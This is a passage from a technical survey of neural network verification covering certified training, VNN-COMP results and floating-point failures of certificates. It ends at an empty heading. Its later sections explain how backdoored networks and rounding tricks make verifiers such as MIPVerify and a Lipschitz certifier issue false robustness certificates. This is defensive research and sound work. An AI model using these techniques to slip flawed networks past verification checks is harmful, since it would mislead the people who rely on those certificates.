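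Another option is to compute tight bounds once, before the first split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, from May 2026, tests this in Marabou, a verifier that normally uses DeepPoly and goes back to it after the first split. The new method places joint constraints on a group of two or three neurons from a single layer. The number of joint constraints grows quickly with group size, from four for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

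The test used 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, dual-core machines with 4 GB of memory, and a limit of 14,100 seconds, or nearly four hours. The table gives the number of queries solved, whether with a proof or a counterexample:

| Initial bounds | Piecewise linear networks (272 queries) | Other networks (72 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 174 | 28 |
| Joint constraints on a few neurons | 245 | 56 |
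| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 40 | 54 |

Branch and bound solved 49% more queries with joint constraints on a few neurons than with DeepPoly. Constraining nearly all the neurons took up most of the time limit on the piecewise linear networks, leaving little for the search. On the largest of these networks, with eight layers of 100 neurons, branch and bound solved 33 of 100 queries with DeepPoly, 98 with a few neurons constrained and none with nearly all constrained. DeepPoly was still faster on several dozen easy queries that did not need the joint constraints.

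The results are again numbers of queries solved and running times, not bounds at the cutoff. They also depend on the time limit. With a limit of four hours, on a network with softmax and multiplication, the method with constraints on nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, in an average of 6,485 seconds each. The method with only a few constrained neurons solved 29, in an average of 54 seconds each. With a limit of ten minutes, the second method would probably have solved more queries than the first.

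## Experiments on how training changes the tightness of certificates

The same relaxation can be much tighter on one network than on another. Wong and Kolter applied their bound to pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to make the bound small. On a dataset of human movements recorded by sensors, with ε = 0.05, PGD found errors on 63.82% of the inputs for the ordinary network, and the bound failed to certify 81.56%. For the second network, PGD found errors on 21.52%, and the bound failed to certify 21.90%. The share of inputs for which PGD found no error and the bound gave no certificate was therefore about 18% for the ordinary network and 0.4% for the second.

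On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the bound certified none of the images for the ordinary network and 94.18% for the other network. Loose bounds explain only a small part of that difference, because the ordinary network misclassified 81.68% of the images under PGD attack.

A network trained with one relaxation can also be harder to certify with another. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) cite a test of a semidefinite certificate and Wong and Kolter's certificate, in which each worked much less well on a network trained with the other.

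### Training on the upper bound

Certified training replaces the ordinary loss with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. The computer can differentiate the whole bound computation with respect to the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can lower the bound. Wong and Kolter's lower bound on a margin shows what there is to change. It has the form

bound = c − ε Σ|aᵢ| − Σ |lⱼ|·max(0, νⱼ)

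Here c combines the biases and the value at the centre of the region, and a contains the coefficients at the input. The last sum runs over the unstable neurons, with νⱼ taken from the backward pass. In the running example the three parts are 2.5, 2 and 2, which gives −1.5.

Smaller weights reduce the middle term. The last term is the looseness introduced by the relaxation. A neuron stops contributing to this term when it becomes stable or when later layers stop using its output.

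Multiplying the inputs of h₁ and h₂ in the running example by a factor t between 0 and 1 shows the effect. The true minimum margin stays at 0.5, at the input (1, 1), but the linear bound becomes 0.5 − 2t and the interval bound 0.5 − 4t:

| t | True minimum | Linear relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At t = 0.1 even interval propagation certifies the network, but the network's output hardly depends on the difference between its inputs. At t = 0 the margin is a linear function, and linear classifiers fit most image datasets poorly.

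Interval arithmetic also ignores cancellation between neurons, as in the running example. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact output range depends on the absolute values of the entries of W₂W₁, whereas the interval range depends on |W₂||W₁|. The two ranges agree only if the products summed in each entry of W₂W₁ never have opposite signs. Training on interval bounds therefore favours weights whose products don't cancel.

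### Training for stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues kept adversarial training and added a term that targets unstable neurons directly. For each ReLU with input limits l and u, they add

−tanh(1 + u·l)

to the loss, with a small weight. The product u·l is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, so lowering this term moves the two limits towards the same side of zero. They compute the limits with interval arithmetic during training and use the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues afterwards.

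The table shows their results on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where each row adds one change to the row above:

| Training | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Very small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| ReLUs that rarely switch removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
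| Stability term | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of one hour per image, and the other rows cover all 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes per image. Most of the gain in verified accuracy came from the simple penalty on the weights. Adding the stability term then made solving 13 times faster. The solving times exclude the 4 to 10 seconds per image that the verifier spends on intermediate bounds, so verification as a whole became less than four times faster.

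Adding the stability term hardly changed accuracy under PGD (from 95.12% to 95.13%), so here it made the network easier to verify without noticeably changing its robustness. A larger weight on the term reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number without it and made solving 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

The term had a larger downside on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It raised verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but lowered accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78% and test accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. The network trained with the term is probably less robust than the one trained without it, but the verifier can prove robustness on many more inputs within two minutes.

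### Training with intervals

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained networks on the loosest bound, interval propagation. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reran this method, with later improvements to its initialization and regularization, alongside its successors. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a branch-and-bound verifier certified 93.80% of the test images for the interval-trained network, and the network still classified 94.30% correctly under attack. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 35.28% and 35.48%. The verifier therefore left only 0.50% of the MNIST images and 0.20% of the CIFAR-10 images unresolved.

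To look for mechanisms inside the trained networks, Mao and colleagues also ran each network on 50 random perturbations of each image and counted the neurons that switched between on and off. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, interval training left about a third as many switching neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Sampling can miss neurons that can switch, but for the certified networks the count was close to the upper bound computed with intervals.

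### The paradox of certified training

If training can adapt a network to a loose bound, it should do even better with a tighter one, which leaves the network more freedom. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this with five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each relaxation, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 using the relaxation it was trained with. To measure tightness separately, they applied all five relaxations to one ordinarily trained network and computed the area under each curve of verified accuracy against ε.

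| Relaxation | Tightness | Verified accuracy after training | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | high |

hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact linear relations elsewhere. CROWN-IBP (R) takes its intermediate bounds from intervals and its final bound from CROWN. Intervals came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture that Jovanović and colleagues tried, and CROWN-IBP (R) was slightly ahead in the sixth.

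On the same weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least the images that a looser one does, so its best achievable verified accuracy is at least as high. Tightness itself therefore can't be the problem. Gradient descent must be failing to find weights that achieve this accuracy, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons, which the last two columns of the table record.

CROWN's lower bound can be discontinuous in the network's weights. For example, the function max(0, x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a trainable bias w, has a true minimum of 1 for any w between −1 and 1. CROWN chooses the slope of its lower line by comparing the magnitudes of the ReLU's input limits, w − 1 and w + 1. If w is zero or below, it uses slope 0 and gets the exact bound, 1. If w is positive, it uses slope 1 and the bound is only w. Increasing w slightly above zero therefore lowers the bound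 from 1 to almost 0, but the gradient for negative w is zero and doesn't reflect this drop. Interval bounds are exact for every w in this range.

DeepZ has no such jumps, because its slope u/(u − l) moves smoothly to 0 or 1 as a neuron becomes stable. But the slope is a ratio whose terms depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add these ratios. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest polynomial degree that can appear in the final bound when the first layer's weights move along the gradient. Sensitivity is 1 for intervals, but their formula allows up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The resulting loss can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

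The table fits this account, but five relaxations are too few to separate the causes, especially as the three tightest are all highly sensitive. In a second, more direct test of discontinuity, Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals at every ReLU, either by a constant or by an amount that jumps between zero and that constant. With a constant of 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% verified accuracy. Sparse jumps gave 81.8%, perhaps because the intervals were narrower on average, but jumps a thousand times as frequent gave 57.0%. Frequent discontinuities therefore harm training, though a few can be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

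They also tried to fix the tight relaxations, but none of the modified versions beat intervals. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, made it looser. The paradox has exceptions when training combines relaxations or uses other settings. When Mao and colleagues reran the experiments, a version of CROWN-IBP beat intervals on TinyImageNet (22.14% verified accuracy against 19.82%) and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but lost there at 8/255.

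### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods keep the interval bound but give it less influence. A training loss doesn't have to be a valid bound, because a verifier checks the finished network anyway. MTL-IBP, one of the simplest, minimizes

(1 − α) · (loss at a PGD example) + α · (interval bound on the loss)

In the running example, an attack finds a loss of 0.47, intervals give 3.53, and setting α = 0.01 gives 0.50. SABR instead computes the interval bound on a small box around an adversarial example, and TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest.

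Two methods from 2026 use a teacher, a second network with the same architecture that has had only adversarial training. In CC-Dist, De Palma trains the certified network to produce values in its last hidden layer similar to the teacher's. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the correct label in the attack part of the loss with the teacher's class probabilities on the unaltered image.

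The interval part needs little weight. On TinyImageNet, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* varied α, the weight on this part, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while verified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

For each network, Mao and colleagues used a local linear approximation to compute the ratio of the exact output range to the range given by interval bounds. At small ε, the networks with the highest verified accuracy had ratios close to zero, so interval bounds alone would prove little about them, and certifying them requires branch and bound, which takes more computation. At large ε, the ratios were much higher, and their relationship to verified accuracy was unclear.

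### Current accuracies

The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy, in that order, as percentages. The first four rows come from Mao and colleagues, and the CC-Dist row contains De Palma's averages over six training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / – / – | 91.27 / – / – | 47.96 / – / – |
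| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18 / 72.42 / ≈0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈0 | 46.79 / 33.16 / ≈0 |
| Intervals | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

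The zeros in the second row are weak evidence because Mao and colleagues tested only ten images per network. They allowed 1,000 seconds for each image and certified none. De Palma's adversarially trained networks, tested on 500 images each, also had verified accuracy near zero on CIFAR-10, but the one for TinyImageNet reached 17.4%, against 32.6% for the network from certified training on the same images. At this small ε, a verifier can certify a fair number of images even when a network has had only adversarial training.

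The differences among the last three rows are also small compared with the effects of tuning. Better tuning raised the verified accuracy of interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* retrained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and teacher and reported a verified accuracy of 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure.

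The gap between adversarial and certified training is much larger. At 2/255, the robust accuracy of the AD-CERT network lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. For the adversarially trained network, attacks give an upper limit of 72.42%, but verification gives a lower limit near zero. Anyone who needs a proof for a particular image has to use the AD-CERT network, which makes ten more errors per hundred unaltered images than the adversarially trained network and twelve more than the ordinary one.

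Someone who wants the network with the fewest errors under attack, whether or not its robustness is proven, might still prefer the adversarially trained one, because its attack accuracy is higher in all three columns. This choice assumes that the attacks missed few errors.

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 98.53% verified accuracy and 99.25% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% clean accuracy for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it loses almost 38 points of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training, and adversarial training accounts for only about 12 of them.

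Part of that loss may come from using ReLU networks rather than from certification itself. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change with its input, reaches 40.39% verified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy at 8/255, both higher than AD-CERT's. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. AD-CERT does better at the smaller radii, and SortNet's verified accuracy on TinyImageNet is only 18.18%.

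## What verification competitions show about unresolved cases

Developers usually test their own verifiers, with networks and time limits they choose. The annual competition VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same problems, so its results show how often current tools run out of time before reaching an answer.

### How the competition works

All networks come in the ONNX file format and all properties in VNN-LIB. Each team picks one of three types of Amazon cloud machine that cost about the same to rent. Two have a GPU, and the third has more processors instead. The organizers run every tool and allow extra time for slow start-up. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related instances) also sets the time limit for each instance. The limits for a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 had budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours.

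The teams may tune their tools to the benchmarks. In 2025 they had to choose their settings before the organizers published the final instances (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The results therefore show what a verifier can do when its own developers configure it.

For each benchmark, the organizers add up each tool's points (ten for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one) and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much towards the ranking as one with 1,080. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the rest go into an extended track.

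### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth. An instance counts as open if the tool timed out, crashed or returned "unknown".

| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or invalid | Open |
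|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN and the cutting planes of BICCOS, and left 6.2% of the instances open. Vibecheck came close behind, although its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck uses similar techniques, including optimized slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading tools seemed to be converging on this combination, and Ladner and colleagues describe the best tools of 2026 in the same way.

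SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting contributes, because it runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never divides the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so α,β-CROWN's advantage was mostly in proving true properties. The comparison is somewhat unfair to single relaxations because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several benchmarks leave out images that CROWN can certify. On a malware benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

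### Where the open cases are

α,β-CROWN settled every instance of 13 benchmarks. Five others contain 190 of its 208 open instances:

| Benchmark | Instances | Open | Time limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 200 | 77 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 | 100 s |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 180 | 28 | 30 s on average |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 23 | 100 s |
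| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 22 | 6 min on average |

The overall figure of 6.2% depends heavily on one easy benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Almost a third of all instances come from safeNLP, and α,β-CROWN settled every one of those. It left 9.1% of the remaining instances open.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 25 properties and refuted 127 on the CORA benchmark. They probably left the same 28 open, which would make these instances hard for this whole family of methods at such a short time limit.

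The status of the 77 open ViT instances is less clear. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which a strong PGD attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong or invalid answers on other benchmarks, so its ViT proofs need independent confirmation.

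In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 regular-track instances (1,493 proved and 1,082 refuted) and left 4.6% open. The open share was higher in 2026 because the regular track gained eight benchmarks, including ViT. On the 16 benchmarks common to both years, it fell from 4.6% to 3.4%. Nearly all of this improvement was on CIFAR-100, where open instances fell from 71 to 40. The number hardly changed on CORA (27 to 28) or TinyImageNet (25 to 23). Some instances also differ between the years, so small changes are weak evidence that verifiers got better or worse. On a benchmark about aircraft maintenance, for example, α,β-CROWN settled all 62 properties in both years, but 23 were false in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

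### Network size and difficulty

Three benchmarks show how little the number of parameters reveals about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu networks produce advice for aircraft on avoiding collisions, and each has 300 neurons. In the original experiments on these properties, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now resolve every property within two minutes.

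VGG-16 is a classifier for large photographs and has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers. Its perfect result is limited evidence about large networks, because the 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. If only a few pixels can change, most neurons are likely to stay stable, so a relaxation introduces little error.

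The transformers are tiny, but every pixel can change by up to 1/255, and a verifier has to relax softmax and products of variables in addition to the ReLUs. To make verification easier, the proposers used only two or three layers and replaced the usual layer normalization with batch normalization.

Transformers in practical use are far larger. A standard "base" vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as either network in the benchmark. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, or nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. No benchmark in the regular track requires verifying a language model. The nearest is safeNLP, in which an existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, that takes the list as input. Similarly, the object-detection benchmark replaces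 most of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one. The competition therefore provides no evidence that current verifiers could certify a large transformer against changes to its whole input.

### How the choice of instances affects the results

The share of benchmark instances left unresolved usually differs from the share of ordinary test images that a verifier would leave unresolved. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude images that CROWN can certify easily, so the remaining instances are harder than average.

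The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows the size of this effect. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained with MTL-IBP, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5.0%. Kaulen then chose ten images per network for the competition, including three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN left 37% of the competition instances unresolved, partly because the time limits were shorter but mainly because Kaulen had deliberately chosen hard ones.

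Even in the full test sets, timeouts can obscure which network is more robust. Two of the six networks were trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255:

| Network | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The narrower network's verified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but the wider network could still be more robust. All of these networks were trained to be easy to verify. A verifier could leave far more images unresolved on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, as happened with De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

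The participants vote on the benchmarks, and this may favour some tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Four of the seven contain 146 of the tool's 208 open instances, so the team did not simply choose problems that its tool could solve. But proposing a benchmark that rival tools can't solve helps a team in the ranking. On the team's benchmark for the stability of neural controllers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, and no other tool settled more than nine. The vote may also keep out kinds of network that few tools support.

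### What an open instance can mean

Like verified accuracy, the competition's scores count verdicts rather than bounds, so they can't show how loose the bounds were on unresolved instances or how many of those instances could have been resolved with a little more time.

An open property may also be false. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers, most of whose weights are +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of its 45 properties and left nine open, and no tool proved any of the 45. In 2025, α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of 45 on this benchmark, so most of the nine are probably false too.

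SoundnessBench provides more direct evidence. Some of its networks contain counterexamples deliberately hidden to make them hard for attacks such as PGD to find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties. PyRAT refuted only seven and left 39 open, at least 38 of which were therefore false. The benchmark is artificial, so the proportion would be different on ordinary networks, but the result shows that treating open instances as "probably robust" can be badly wrong.

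### Whether verifiers leave the same instances open

In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, König (2025) examined whether tools fail on the same instances, which total scores do not show. The study used eight complete verifiers and 79 networks from the verification literature. Unlike the competition teams, König ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user might. The main test used 100 images per network, ε = 0.012 and a limit of one hour per instance.

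Three of the verifiers used a GPU. On networks with ReLUs and no max pooling, they settled the following numbers of instances, out of 2,500 for each dataset:

| Verifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | 2,364 |
| All three | 948 | 1,048 |

At least one of the other two verifiers settled 61 of the 253 MNIST instances that β-CROWN left open, and 536 of the 672 it left open on CIFAR-10. BaDNB came last on one dataset and first on the other, so a user who chose a verifier by its MNIST results would have chosen badly for CIFAR-10.

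Only part of this variation comes from how tight the bounds are. At least one tool settled 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances, and the property was false in 2,262 of them, so the tools differed there mostly in finding counterexamples. BaDNB also failed on many MNIST instances because it did not support the network or had another technical problem, and the other two tools returned mostly unexplained errors on CIFAR-10. König's results are therefore more useful for choosing which tools to try than for judging the limits of their relaxations.

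König found the same pattern in the results of VNN-COMP 2022, where the developers had tuned their tools. The verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each settled many instances that the other left open.

Running two verifiers for half the time each can settle more instances than running one for the full time. König calculated the effect for verifiers that use only a CPU. On the CIFAR-10 networks, with up to an hour per instance, Neurify settled 915 instances and VeriNet settled 841. When each verifier had up to half an hour per instance, the two together settled 963. The gain was smaller on MNIST, where VeriNet alone settled 1,799 instances and VeriNet and nnenum together settled 1,817.

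## Reports of certificates that fail in floating-point arithmetic

The soundness proofs above assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round almost every result. Rounding can make a certificate false if the verifier computes a lower bound that is slightly too high, or if the deployed network produces slightly different scores from the real-number network in the proof. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of failure, mostly with networks or inputs designed for the purpose.

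### Rounding and the order of addition

Single precision, the usual 32-bit format for running networks, keeps 24 binary digits. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53 digits. Let ω = 2⁵³. In double precision the next number above ω is ω + 2, so the computer rounds ω + 1 back to ω. The order of addition then changes the result:

1 + 1 + ω − ω = 2

ω + 1 + 1 − ω = 0

The first line needs no rounding and gives the correct answer. In the second, each 1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it to ω.

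A neuron may add up thousands of products in an order that depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs in a batch. Two correct programs can therefore compute different scores for the same network and image, although the difference is usually tiny.

Verifiers can guard against their own rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting interval always contains the exact answer and the result of any program that adds the numbers in the same order, but it may not contain the result of a program that uses another order. The sum in the first line above needs no rounding, so its interval contains only 2 and misses the 0. In the second order, outward rounding gives an interval from 0 to 4, which contains both.

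In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that such sums exist for every standard floating-point format if the deployed program may add the numbers in any order. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

### Attacks on complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify without changing the network. They trained image classifiers against PGD and then searched for an image that MIPVerify only just certifies:

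1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify certified it but did not certify a version darker by less than one part in ten million.
2. They used the solver to find the input in the perturbation region with the smallest margin, which was then almost zero.
3. They made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input until the network, running in PyTorch, gave a different answer.

Jia and Rinard found false certificates for each of the PyTorch convolution routines they tested. The altered images were inside the perturbation region even when checked in double precision, so rounding at the region's edge did not cause the failures. They also built a network for which CROWN gives wrong results, but to do so they had to choose its weights and architecture themselves.

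Zombori and colleagues instead targeted the arithmetic inside the solver. In 2021 they built a network with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its answers, and MIPVerify certified the network as robust. Szász and colleagues later ran other verifiers on it. MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which also rely on optimization, missed the backdoor too. DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the double-precision version of β-CROWN detected it, because the bounds from ordinary bound propagation include the output that triggers it.

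### Networks that respond to the order of addition

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally on some computers and give wrong answers on others. They started with an MNIST classifier from Wong and Kolter and added a "detector" neuron that computes a fixed sum. Depending on the result, the rest of the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or changes its answers, which reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

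They tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. The table shows how many of the ten configurations missed each backdoor:

| Network | Sum in the detector | Usual result | Result that triggers the backdoor | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 in single precision, 1 in double | the result in the precision that the verifier does not use | 10 of 10 |
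| Order1 | 15 rounds of adding ω in quarters, then 1, then −ω in quarters | 0 | any other value | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then ω − ω | 2 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 512 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

Order1 is easy for verifiers because outward rounding in the usual order of addition already covers the dangerous values. In Order2 and Order3, the usual order involves no rounding, so the intervals have no width. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck, for example because the verifier used unusually wide intervals or added in a different order.

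Szász and colleagues ran the backdoored networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Order1 changed its answers in five environments, Order2 in one, and Order3 in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, changing the batch size alone switched Order1's backdoor on or off. The certificates for Order2 and Order3 are also true of the real-number network, so these failures show that the verifiers proved a statement about that network rather than the deployed program, not that they made a mathematical error.

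### False certificates from Lipschitz bounds

Another kind of incomplete verifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change. If the input moves a distance ε, the margin changes by at most Lε, so a margin greater than Lε certifies the input. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. To get L, the verifier multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector.

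In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that rounding could make a robustness certifier by Leino and colleagues compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with very small weights. The certifier would then certify any input with a positive margin as robust at any distance.

An attacker can create small weights without changing what the network computes, by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next. In exact arithmetic this hardly affects L. But the smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and the computer rounds the square of 10⁻²³ to 0. If this makes one layer's computed norm 0, the product of all the layers' norms is also 0.

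The same program also had two coding errors unrelated to rounding. One produced Lipschitz constants that were far too small after the same rescaling. At ε = 1.58, the program reported 98.42% verified accuracy on MNIST, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The other made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal. The program also estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which is unsound even in theory because it approaches the norm from below.

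Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose tools check proofs about the code itself. The replacement does all its calculations with exact fractions, but its proof still describes a network that runs in real arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this matters when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

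Murray first searched for false certificates at any radius in three ordinary networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. In single precision, this search found 30 per network, all at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A second search attacked every certified test image at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 and found no false certificates, but it considered only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values.

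Murray then altered the networks by adding a large constant, such as one million for MNIST, to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In single precision, numbers just below one million are 1/16 apart, so the computer loses much of the original signal before it subtracts the constant. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% test accuracy, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates were false for the altered Fashion MNIST network, and at least 370 for the altered CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of the certificates issued for CIFAR-10.

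### Why a large margin gives protection

Suppose that a verifier computes a lower bound b on the margin, with a rounding error of at most e₁. Suppose also that rounding changes the deployed network's margin by at most e₂ at any input in the region. Then

deployed margin ≥ b − e₁ − e₂

The certificate is safe if b is greater than e₁ + e₂. In the running example, the network does seven additions and subtractions on numbers no larger than about 5, so single-precision rounding can change the margin by at most a few millionths. The margin's exact minimum, 0.5, is more than 100,000 times larger than that. If the constant in the margin were 4.0000001 instead of 4.5, the minimum would be 0.0000001 and rounding could make it negative.

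A loose relaxation gives some extra protection against rounding error, because the true minimum margin is higher than the lower bound b by the relaxation gap. An exact verifier has no such gap, which is why Jia and Rinard could get so close to the boundary. Branch and bound is between the two because it stops as soon as every case has a positive bound, so a final bound just above zero doesn't mean the true margin is that small.

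Murray's altered networks show that a certificate's margin has to be large relative to the rounding error of the particular network. Their certificates had almost the same margins as those of the original networks, but the rounding errors were about a million times larger.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

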